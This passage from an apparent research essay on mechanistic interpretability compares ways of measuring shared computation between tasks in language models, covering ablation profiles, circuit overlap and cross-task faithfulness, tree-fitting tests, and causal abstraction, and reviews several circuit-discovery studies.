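| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If v_A is the row for task A, the similarity of two tasks is the cosine of their rows:

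s(A, B) = (v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖ ‖v_B‖)

For A and B, the products of matching entries add up to 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.72 + 0 = 1.46, and the lengths of the rows are 1.21 and 1.22, so the cosine is 0.99. The cosine is 0.53 for A and C and 0.64 for B and C.

A and C look moderately similar even though A depends mainly on head 1 and C on head 2. Most of their similarity comes from head 3, which every task needs. Without head 3, the cosine falls to 0.21 for A and C and to 0.36 for B and C, but stays at 0.98 for A and B. Head 3 is shared computation, so a measure of how much A and C have in common should include it. But it is little help in identifying which tasks are closest, and in a real model many such heads could make every pair of tasks look alike.

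This measure requires only a way to ablate parts of the model, not a complete circuit, so it has the same problems as ablation. For instance, the table could show a loss near 0 for a head that both tasks normally use, because backup heads can take over when that head is ablated.

### From distances to a tree

We can turn the similarities into distances by subtracting them from 1, which gives 0.01 for A and B, 0.47 for A and C, and 0.36 for B and C. Hierarchical clustering joins the closest pair first. It then joins C to that pair at the average of the two remaining distances, 0.42:

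```
          0.42
        ┌──┴───┐
      0.01     │
      ┌─┴─┐    │
      A   B    C
```

Leaving out head 3 gives a tree of the same shape, with C joining at 0.71.

The drawing puts A and B equally far from C, although their measured distances from C differ. These tasks fail the three-task test given earlier, which requires the two pairs that share the least computation to share equal amounts. That test assumes all tasks are equally far from the trunk. In a more flexible kind of tree, branches can differ in length, and the distance between two tasks is the length of the path between them.

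Any three tasks fit a tree of this kind as long as no distance is longer than the sum of the other two. Our distances break this rule, because the distance between A and C is 0.47, which is more than 0.01 + 0.36. The angle between two rows is a true distance, unlike one minus the cosine, so angles always satisfy the rule. The angles are 9.4° for A and B, 58.2° for A and C, and 50.2° for B and C. They fit a tree with branches of 8.7° to A, 0.7° to B and 49.5° to C.

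Testing the more flexible tree therefore takes at least four tasks. The test is called the four-point condition. For tasks W, X, Y and Z, compute three sums:

- d(W, X) + d(Y, Z)
- d(W, Y) + d(X, Z)
- d(W, Z) + d(X, Y)

In a tree, the two largest sums must be equal. Suppose W and X are at one end of a middle branch and Y and Z are at the other. The paths from W to X and from Y to Z don't cross the middle branch, but both paths in each of the other two sums do. Those two sums are therefore equal, and larger than the first by twice the length of that branch. Some tree fits all the distances exactly if and only if every set of four tasks passes this test and no distance is longer than a detour through a third task.

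The four direction tasks that Driscoll and colleagues gave their recurrent networks show how a set can fail. Each task either keeps the direction visible or hides it, and requires a response in either the same direction or the opposite one. If two tasks are at distance 1 when they share one of these features and 2 when they share neither, the three sums are 2, 2 and 4, so the two largest sums, 4 and 2, are unequal.

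With real measurements, the two largest sums will almost never match exactly. A simple score for the mismatch is the gap between them divided by the gap between the largest and smallest sums. The score is 0 for a perfect tree and 1 for the direction tasks.

### Shared heads in two tasks

The remaining measures start with a circuit for each task. One is the Jaccard index of the circuits' parts or edges. Another tests whether task B's circuit can do task A:

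f(A ← B) = (m_A(C_B) − m_A(∅)) / (m_A(G) − m_A(∅))

This is the earlier formula for faithfulness, except that it measures performance on A using the circuit from B. Unlike the Jaccard index, it can change when A and B are swapped. If A is a step of B, we expect B's circuit to be able to perform A, but not A's circuit to perform B.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification (IOI) with the coloured objects task, which looks quite different. A coloured objects prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. They found both circuits in GPT-2 Medium by swapping activations along particular paths through the model. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the circuits, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78.

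The IOI and coloured-objects circuits both detect a repeated word and use it to direct the mover heads. In IOI, three inhibition heads direct the mover heads away from the repeated name. The coloured-objects circuit instead uses three "content gatherer" heads to direct them towards the right colour. The only other difference between the circuits is a head that lowers the score of a wrong name.

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues examined the task of completing a year with a later one. Its circuit had 18 components, of which 4 were also in the coloured objects circuit. They report this overlap as 22%, which is 4 divided by the size of one circuit. The Jaccard index instead divides by the 42 components in either circuit, which gives about 0.10, so the contrast with IOI is stronger than it looks. A task about capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with both main tasks, and all four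 were mover heads. Much of what tasks share may therefore be the final step of copying out an answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar problem about its own two tasks. Both require a yes or no, so the results can't show whether the tasks share the weighing of evidence or only the production of the answer.

Merullo and colleagues also found that heads outside a circuit can still do its job. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the coloured objects questions right. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the head that lowers wrong answers to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The increase isn't very surprising, since the intervention supplied the wrong colours. But the mover heads then paid less attention to those colours, as expected from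 the IOI circuit, which is more informative than the rise in accuracy.

The overlap was smaller in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of XL's top ten heads for IOI also acted as mover heads in the coloured objects task. A model with many heads of the same type can use different ones for the same job, so counting shared heads can miss the similarity.

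### Circuits for related string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) chose tasks with a clearer relation to one another. They trained a small transformer on ten string-editing operations, including copying, repeating, reversing, and swapping the first and last symbols. They found a set of neurons for each operation and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each set reproduced the full model's output probabilities.

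The circuits for repeating and swapping could also copy, but the copying circuit could not repeat or swap. This fits a decomposition in which copying is a step in both repeating and swapping. The copying circuit did score 0.64 on swapping when every symbol was counted, but most symbols are the same in a copied string and a swapped one. On the symbols that differ, it scored only 0.01. Counting every symbol could therefore make two tasks seem to share computation when they only have similar answers.

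The ablation method may also have affected the result. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the copying circuit on the swapping task, they fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average value for copying. If some of those neurons encode which task to perform, their averages would have signalled copying to the circuit. The fixed values would then partly explain why the circuit failed to swap.

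Overlap gave a different picture from performance. Most pairs had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, while the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. Yet these three did worse on other tasks than most circuits. Mondorf and colleagues also measured containment, which divides the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller circuit:

M(A, B) = |C_A ∩ C_B| / min(|C_A|, |C_B|)

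The copying circuit, the smallest of the ten, was largely contained in the others. But a larger circuit would contain more of any other circuit by chance. The circuit for putting the second of two strings first kept 39% of the model's neuron activations, so on average it would contain 39% of a randomly chosen circuit.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined the repeating and reversing circuits. Neither circuit alone could do "echo", which copies a string and adds its last symbol again, but the two together got 78% right. The researchers see this as a sign of some modularity. The combined circuit is also a larger part of a model that can already do echo, so it would help to know how much adding the same number of other neurons to the repeating circuit improves its accuracy on echo.

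### Language and arithmetic

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) has the most detailed set of comparisons. They found circuits for ten tasks in five language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if an edge carried its value from another input. For their main results, they kept the 2.5% of edges with the largest estimated effects.

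Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for calculating with digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and with words ("two times one plus three"), and each circuit did the other's task about as well as its own. They found a different circuit for writing out the same expressions in words without calculating. They conclude that circuits depend more on the ability a task requires than on its vocabulary, and that the models largely separate arithmetic from language.

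Two of the tasks test whether a common step in a hand-drawn hierarchy shows up in the model. In one, the model has to find the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. In the other, it has to find the head word of the lowest phrase in a short sentence, such as "students" in "many students study". Both are kinds of parsing, so someone drawing up a hierarchy might put them together. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

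| Source of the circuit | Score on calculating | Score on writing out | Score on parsing expressions | Score on parsing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Writing out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Parsing expressions | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The circuit for parsing sentences scored only 0.18 on parsing expressions. In all five models, it did worse on that task than any of the other nine circuits. Even the circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects scored 0.31 in Qwen3-8B, over half the score of the circuit for parsing expressions. It scored that high partly because the main tests counted only the first token of the answer. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole expression, most of the linguistic circuits did worse.

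The scores also depend strongly on direction. The circuit for writing out expressions scored 0.40 on parsing them, but the parsing circuit scored only 0.05 on writing them out. A single distance between the two tasks can't represent this difference.

We can use these numbers to roughly check the four-point condition. To get the distance between two tasks, we divide each score by that of the task's own circuit, average the two directions, and subtract the result from 1. For calculating and writing out, the two ratios are 0.80 and 0.41, so the distance is about 0.40. The three sums for the four tasks in the table are then 1.43, 1.14 and 0.92. The gap between the two largest is 57% of the full range, so a tree fits these tasks badly. It fits much better if we replace the parsing tasks with calculating in words and turning words back into an expression. The sums are then 0.69, 0.68 and 0.06,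 and the gap is 2% of the range. Ten tasks form 210 sets of four, so we can't estimate from these two examples how often a tree fits, but they show that it can fit one part of a set of tasks and not another.

Kisako and colleagues drew a tree for each model and compared the heights at which different trees joined the same pairs of tasks. The heights correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but only at 0.45 to 0.59 between Llama-3.1-8B and the others. The high correlations show that the models gave similar trees, but they don't show that a tree fits the tasks.

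### Whether the measures agree

The overlap between two circuits often overstates or understates how well one performs on the other's task. Rai and colleagues found circuits for two variants of a task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that overlapped a lot, with a Jaccard index of 0.46. Yet one circuit scored only 39% on the other variant, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit, so the shared edges evidently left out something essential for that variant.

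*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the opposite for subject-verb agreement. Circuits from different groups of inputs had different edges, but the edges specific to one group worked almost as well on the others, at 0.94 to 0.99 of a common standard. Circuits from different groups also overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches within one group. Low overlap in this case reflects noise in the search more than any difference between the inputs. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a useful baseline for such comparisons, the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same task's examples.

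The choice of measure can also change the conclusion about a group of tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared tasks that require knowledge of language itself, such as grammar, with tasks that use language for something else. Measuring the overlap between circuits revealed no consistent region for the first group. When the study tested how well each circuit did the other tasks, the first group's circuits were more similar to one another than to the rest, although circuit size had some influence on the scores.

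The measured overlap also depends on the size of the parts being counted. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a task's circuits had almost no neurons in common, but they did share larger components. There is less evidence on how the measures that don't need circuits compare with one another. *GradientSpace* (2025) computed gradients for 500 pairs of sentences in Llama-2-7B and found that the similarity of the sentences' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients. However, the sentences varied in meaning and were not different tasks.

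We should expect the measures to disagree somewhat, because they detect different relations. Two tasks can share most of their attention heads and interfere with each other in training, yet still have circuits that cannot replace each other. A hierarchy could therefore be accurate under one measure and wrong under another, so "shares much computation" is too vague to define a single tree.

Premise 3 requires measures that are both informative and independent of circuit discovery. Overlap and performance on another task both require circuits, so using them to check those circuits would be circular. Ablation profiles don't require a whole circuit, but they use the same interventions as circuit discovery, so an error in the ablation could affect both in the same way. Measures based on activations, probes, gradients and fine-tuning are more independent. Researchers can compute them all without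 finding a circuit, so premise 3 is true in the limited sense that some hierarchy is available before circuit discovery.

It is much less certain that this would be a hierarchy of shared computation. The best evidence comes from fine-tuning, where freezing shared components reduced the damage that training on one task did to another. But that experiment relied on a circuit-finding method to identify the components, and freezing them prevented only part of the damage. A better test would use networks trained to carry out several known programs that share some operations. Researchers could first calculate the distances that require less compute, then check whether those distances predict which operations the programs share. The toy tasks in the 2024 post would not be enough alone, because a network can learn them without following their structure.

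## Choosing which behaviours to study

Premise 5, that distances between tasks can point researchers to behaviours worth studying, doesn't require the hierarchy to be ground truth. Which behaviour to choose depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

A narrow task is the better choice for someone who wants to find a complete circuit, because it probably uses fewer parts of the model. Indirect object identification (IOI) suits this purpose well because it uses one type of sentence and has a one-word answer. But its circuit may reveal little about anything else the model does.

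Researchers who want an explanation that carries over to other behaviours do better to study a step that many tasks use. For example, GPT-2 Medium detects repeated words in both IOI and the coloured objects task. Researchers will usually have to study such a step inside a larger task, because ordinary text rarely requires it alone.

Closely related behaviours are most useful to someone who already has a circuit and wants to know where it stops working. For the IOI circuit, a sentence with three names instead of two is a much better test than arithmetic, which would reveal very little because nobody expects the circuit to work there.

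All three choices depend on where one task ends and another begins, which researchers usually decide before they look at the model. If they draw the boundary in the wrong place, they may find several mechanisms combined, or only part of one.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when two different tasks are treated as one. They mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and ran an ordinary circuit search on the combined set. The addition prompts looked like "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, the model must recall which object goes with which container, so it should complete "The key is in box A and the cup is in box B. Box A contains the" with "key".

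In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with every circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges, the faithfulness scores were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task can't do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does both at least as well as the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses the same mechanism to add numbers and recall objects.

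The edges, however, suggest that the mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the addition and entity binding circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% + 15%), yet it does addition equally well. Over half of the addition circuit's edges must therefore be unnecessary or replaceable.

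The two tasks don't have to be equally common for this to happen. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with a task about continuing repeated sequences. In one mixture, only 30% of the prompts were IOI, but the resulting circuit in GPT-2 small still reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score.

The result depends on the search method, however. With EAP, a cruder way of estimating each edge's effect, the circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can combine mechanisms without a revealing drop in faithfulness, not that this happens with every mixture.

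### Variants of the same task

The IOI comparisons described earlier belong to a larger test of realistic task boundaries, which are less obvious than the one between addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of name, and compared the circuits for 136 pairs across three models. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than a margin for chance. They set the margin by resampling the test prompts to measure how much a circuit's score on its own variant varied. The median margin was 0.056.

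| Task | Worked in both directions | Worked in one direction | Failed in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs worked in both directions. But about three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the overall fraction reflects that task more than tasks in general. In sequence completion, every pair worked in both directions.

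Entity binding shows how closely related tasks can reveal where a mechanism stops applying. Eight of its variants used lists of eight objects and differed only in which position the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first position scored 0.89 on the second, and its score fell gradually to 0.68 by the seventh. On the eighth it dropped to 0.27, while the circuit for the eighth position scored 0.93. Llama's circuit for the first position also did worst on the last, falling from 0.76 on the seventh to 0.52 on the eighth. Rai and colleagues mention an earlier study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, so a boundary between mechanisms within the task is plausible.

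The drop in Qwen doesn't prove that the model has a second mechanism, though. The first position's circuit scored only 0.80 on its own prompts. Six of the other seven circuits scored higher on those prompts, including the one for the eighth position, at 1.22. Perhaps the model uses the same edges for every position and the search missed some of them when it had only first-position prompts.

Failure in both directions is stronger evidence, but some of those seven cases are close. In three, one of the two failures exceeded the margin by about 0.02 or less. In a fourth, the eighth position's circuit scored 0.96 on the third position, whose own circuit scored 1.08. This counted as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. The clearest case is IOI in GPT-2 small with names such as "Mary" replaced by labels such as "Person X". On labels, the circuit for names scored 0.56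 and the labels' own circuit scored 0.83. On names, the circuit for labels scored 0.60 and the names' own circuit scored 0.73.

The margin also accounts only for the choice of test prompts. It doesn't include variation from the search itself, which might produce a somewhat different circuit if repeated on new prompts from the same variant.

### Grouping examples before the search

An ordinary search estimates how much each edge matters on each example, then averages over the dataset. The averaging is what combines the mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples first, an approach they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery. Their version has four steps:

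1. Estimate the effect of every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total effect.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per example, and group examples with similar numbers.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The grouping doesn't use task names, but when the dataset mixed several tasks, every group in all three models contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for IOI groups worked on IOI and scored near zero on sequence completion, and the reverse was true for the sequence completion groups. When Rai and colleagues split the same examples at random, every circuit worked on both tasks.

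Within a single task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, most examples of the two variants went into different groups. The groups' circuits divided clearly by variant in four of these pairs, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

In these smaller tests, the researchers also gave the method the correct number of groups, because its usual rule produced far too many, with a median of 10 where there were only two or three variants. Someone looking for unknown boundaries wouldn't know the correct number.

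Two of the results show why a group isn't the same thing as a mechanism. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written as questions, even though their circuits were nearly interchangeable. On the questions, the symbol circuit scored 1.00 and the question circuit scored 0.97. On the symbols, the question circuit scored 0.90 and the symbol circuit scored 0.93. Conversely, the method put the first and eighth positions in Llama's entity binding in the same group when the dataset included other tasks, even though each position's circuit failed on the other. It separated them when the dataset contained only entity binding at different positions.

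The boundaries the method draws therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right. The method also relies entirely on estimates of edge effects, so any errors in those estimates carry over to the groups.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer two mechanisms from two circuits when there is only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this mainly with a copying task. Each prompt has the form "A B C D E T", then ten other words, then "A B C D E" again, where each letter stands for a word. The model must continue with T.

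All the words in a prompt were about equally common in the model's training data. The study used four frequency ranges, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew on all four. Copying follows the same rule whether the words are rare or common, so any difference between circuits should come from the words or the search. The study ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and produced 75 circuits.

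One-way transfer between circuits for rare and common words doesn't require two separate mechanisms. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer ranges got 92.1% of prompts with more common words right, while circuits from the two more common ranges got only 71.7% right on rarer words. But the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. Most of the pairs in Rai and colleagues' study also worked in only one direction, though size can't directly explain their results because they kept all their circuits at 5% of edges.

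The study then looked for edges that the circuits shared. Edges in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges in all five conditions recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. The study's explanation is that the model has several routes that would work, and small differences in the prompts affect which ones the search keeps.

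Repeated searches in the same condition support this explanation. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches. But across all five models, circuits did about as well on prompts from another search as on prompts from their own search, with an average ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

A more direct test used the edges found in only one condition. The researchers added them to the edges found in all five and measured the gain in accuracy, first on the same condition and then on the others:

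transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on the same condition

A transfer efficiency near 0 means the edges help only with their own condition, and 1 means they help just as much with the others. In the largest model, the gains were 0.756 on the same condition and 0.733 on the others, giving a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The other models ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Adding the same number of random edges to the largest model's core raised accuracy by only 0.01.

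A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on the same condition remained in all five models. The study attributes it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when ablation set activations to zero. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, and the extra edges then improved accuracy by at most 0.004, so there was little advantage to detect. The 160-million-parameter model is more informative, since the extra edges still raised its accuracy by 0.127 both on the same condition and on the others. With mean ablation, the largest model's transfer efficiency fell to 0.66, although the difference was not statistically significant. There is therefore strong evidence that most of the differences between these circuits don't matter, but weaker evidence that none of them do.

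The study also used interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the end of one prompt with its value from a prompt in another frequency range. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same range. But these swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The swaps are therefore better evidence that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words than that it computes the answer the same way.

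### Two ways to score a circuit

Whether two circuits seem to work alike can also depend on which connections researchers keep when they test them. Suppose an attention head sends its output to three later parts of the model, and the circuit search selects only the connection to the first. An **edge-level** evaluation keeps that connection and ablates the other two, while a **source-level** evaluation keeps all three because at least one of the head's edges is in the circuit.

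For the core of edges found in all five conditions, source-level evaluation gave accuracies between 0.51 and 0.99, while edge-level evaluation gave 0.12 to 0.62. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A core that does very little by itself can look almost complete under source-level evaluation, which restores many of the connections that the search left out.

If two tasks use the same heads but connect them differently, each circuit might pass a source-level test on the other task, making the tasks look like one. The overlap of 0.78 between IOI and coloured objects is based on shared heads, so it doesn't measure how many connections the tasks share. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends edge-level scores as the main measure and treats source-level scores as an upper bound.

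### A control with two known mechanisms

The test might have found no separate mechanisms for rare and common words simply because it could not detect separate mechanisms. The study therefore built a task with two separate mechanisms. Each prompt began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, a small transformer had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised during training.

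Seven of ten transformers learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the opposite. This established, before any circuit search, that the two rules relied on different parts. The researchers then applied the same search and tests as before. The results for the six transformers are in the last column, next to those for copying in the largest Pythia model:

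| | Copying words of different frequency | Copying and memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap between repeated searches in one condition (Jaccard index) | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap between conditions (Jaccard index) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.97 | −0.06 |

With two known mechanisms, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the tests can detect a real boundary, at least when it is this clear. In the first column, as with verb agreement, the overlap between conditions is about the same as between repeated searches.

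The control is an easy case because the two rules used different types of components. Two mechanisms that both relied on attention heads in the same layers could be harder to separate. The study also notes that its circuits specify which parts are connected but not at which positions in the text. If two conditions used the same connections at different positions, each condition's circuit could work on the other's prompts, and the difference would go unnoticed.

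### From one task to many

Researchers can also start with one behaviour and then look for where else its mechanism appears. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They chose prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" because they wanted to understand how models plan ahead.

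To find where the model stores the requested length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the number of words requested. They stopped the longer sentence at the point where the shorter one would end, then replaced the activations at "-word" in the longer prompt with those from the shorter one. Doing this between about layers 4 and 18 made the model much more likely to give the final word early. After layer 18 the effect almost vanished, which suggests that the model had already copied the length to later tokens.

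Three attention heads in layer 18 seem to do the reading. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the third is most active near the end. Their combined output grows steadily as the sentence approaches its target length, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

They next tested whether the model uses the same mechanism when the prompt doesn't specify a length. They gave it two random strings of equal length, followed by the start of a third. The model predicted that the third would be about as long as the others. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, it predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. The model represented these inferred lengths much like requested ones. Each length in one format best matched a proportional length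 in the other, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. The arrangement of lengths and positions in the countdown heads also resembled one that earlier researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for deciding where to break lines of text.

To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built a probe from the average output of layer 18's attention at a given distance from the end of a sentence. They ran it on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and 5,000 chat conversations. The places where it responded strongly included the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables and lines of haikus. Haikus and DNA sequences both require the writer to keep track of how much space is left, but someone drawing up a hierarchy by hand would probably not put them near each other.

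A hierarchy is meant to help researchers find widely shared steps like this one, but here they found it without starting from a hierarchy. The method also produces a partial hierarchy, consisting of one step and a list of tasks that might use it. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest the method as a general approach. But it depends on a good first choice of task, and we can't tell from one success how often a narrow task leads to a mechanism with such broad uses.

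The evidence also weakens as the list of tasks grows. The interventions show that stored lengths affect the output for requested sentences and random strings. For tweets, haikus and tables, the only evidence is that the probe responded, and the researchers picked the examples they found interesting from among the strongest responses. A better test would be to ablate the countdown heads and check whether tables lose their alignment or hashes end at the wrong length.

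### Testing a boundary

Suppose someone suspects that Llama uses different mechanisms to recall the first and eighth objects in a list. The circuits for these positions failed in both directions, at 0.52 where the eighth position's own circuit scored 0.91, and 0.79 where the first position's own circuit scored 0.97. Several further tests could help them decide whether the boundary is real:

- **Repeat the search.** *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three searches per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. If circuits from two samples of first-position prompts fail on each other's prompts as badly, the boundary is probably noise.
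- **Change the size of the circuits and the ablation method.** A failure that occurs only at 5% of edges, or only under one kind of ablation, could be due to that choice. The scores should be edge-level in every case.
- **Test the edges that differ.** The researcher can add the first position's own edges to those that both circuits share. If the boundary is real, the extra edges should help much more with the first position than with the eighth.
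- **Swap internal values.** Edges can be the same while carrying different information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study by Franco and colleagues in which the same IOI head carried different signals for different sentence templates. If one mechanism handles every position, some part of the model should indicate which position to read. Replacing its value for "first" with its value for "eighth" should then make the model name the eighth object. The swap has to come before the model has found the answer.
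- **Compare with a random split.** If randomly chosen halves of the same dataset show an equally large difference, the method is producing the boundary itself.

Even a boundary that passes all these tests could be described incorrectly. The eighth object is both the last in the list and the closest to the question. Adding a few unrelated sentences between the list and the question would keep it last but move it further from the question. If the first position's circuit then worked on the eighth object too, the boundary would depend on closeness to the question, and sorting the prompts by list position would misplace the boundary.

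## How depth and granularity set the level of explanation

After choosing a behaviour to explain, researchers must decide how detailed the explanation should be. According to Premise 6, the hierarchy provides a scale for this, with broad explanations near the top and detailed ones further down. But an explanation can become more detailed in two ways. Greater depth means dividing a task into steps and then dividing those steps again. Finer granularity means separating tasks that a coarser account treats as one, such as sums that need a carry and sums that don't.

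The tree in the 2024 post groups whole tasks by shared computation, so moving the cut changes only the granularity. A lower cut might separate indirect object identification (IOI) from the coloured objects task, but it wouldn't show that GPT-2 Medium detects a repeated word in both tasks. Researchers need a tree of steps to represent that, where a lower cut gives more depth.

### Other kinds of level

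The word "level" has two other common uses in this area. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and what hardware carries out the algorithm. One of his examples was a cash register. At the first level, it adds. At the second, it might represent numbers as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary. At the third, metal wheels or electronic circuits carry out the algorithm, which a child could also follow. Cummins's two multiplying machines are alike at the first level but differ at the second.

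A task division can become deeper without leaving Marr's second level. Suppose we explain that a machine adds 27 and 15 by adding the units and then the tens. We could divide the first step further, into finding 7 + 5, writing down the 2 and carrying the 1. Both descriptions are algorithms, and neither mentions wheels or circuits. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a similar example from machine learning. Stochastic gradient descent is a general learning algorithm, Adam is a more specific version of it, and running Adam requires further details, such as the learning rate.

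The other use concerns parts within parts. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver describes levels of mechanism, in which a mechanism's working parts are one level below it. An attention head is a level below the IOI circuit, and the operation that computes the head's attention weights is a level below the head. Task depth would match these levels if every step had its own part, but Cummins's example of multiplying by hand suggests that a step doesn't need one.

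Craver's levels apply only within a single mechanism, so it makes no sense to ask whether a head in the IOI circuit is on the same level as a neuron in a curve detector. Depth has a similar limitation, because dividing the task of addition twice and the task of writing poetry twice won't produce equally detailed explanations. Cutting a large hierarchy at a single depth might therefore explain some tasks in detail and others hardly at all.

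### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out an algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. They then match each variable to some part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition as

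τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. We should get the same result whether we change the network and then translate its state, or translate the change and then run the algorithm.

This equation doesn't specify where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate group of network parts.

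*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might first compute P = x + y and then add z. To test whether some location in the network carries P, we run the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 7). The output should be 12 if the location carries x + y (4 + 5 from the second run, plus the original 3), or 13 if it carries y + z (5 + 7 from the second run, plus the original 1).

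The second input has to be chosen carefully. The paper's own example uses (4, 5, 6), and both hypotheses then predict 12. These are the predictions for three possible sources, always with (1, 2, 3) as the original input:

| What the location carries | Values from (4, 5, 6) | Values from (4, 5, 7) | Values from (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 13 |
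| x + z | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 | 18 |

With (4, 5, 6), every number increases by 3, so the answer shows only how many numbers the location carries. With (4, 6, 8), all seven predictions differ.

Even then, an answer of 13 doesn't show that the network has added x and y, because a location that held 4 and 6 separately would produce the same answer. To rule this out, researchers also have to check that they can't swap x at that location without also swapping y.

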